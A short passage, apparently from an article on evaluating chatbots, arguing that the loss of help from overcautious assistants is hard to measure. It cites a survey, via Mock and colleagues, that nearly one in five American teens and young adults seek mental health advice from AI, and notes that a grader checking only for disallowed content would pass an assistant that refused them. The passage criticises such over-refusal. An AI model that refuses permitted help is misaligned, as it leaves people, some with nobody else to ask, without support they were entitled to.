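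The loss of help to people who benefit from a chatbot is the hardest harm to measure. Nearly one in five American teenagers and young adults use AI for mental health advice, according to a survey that Mock and colleagues cite, and some of them probably have nobody else to ask. A grader that checks only for disallowed content would pass an assistant that refused to talk to them.
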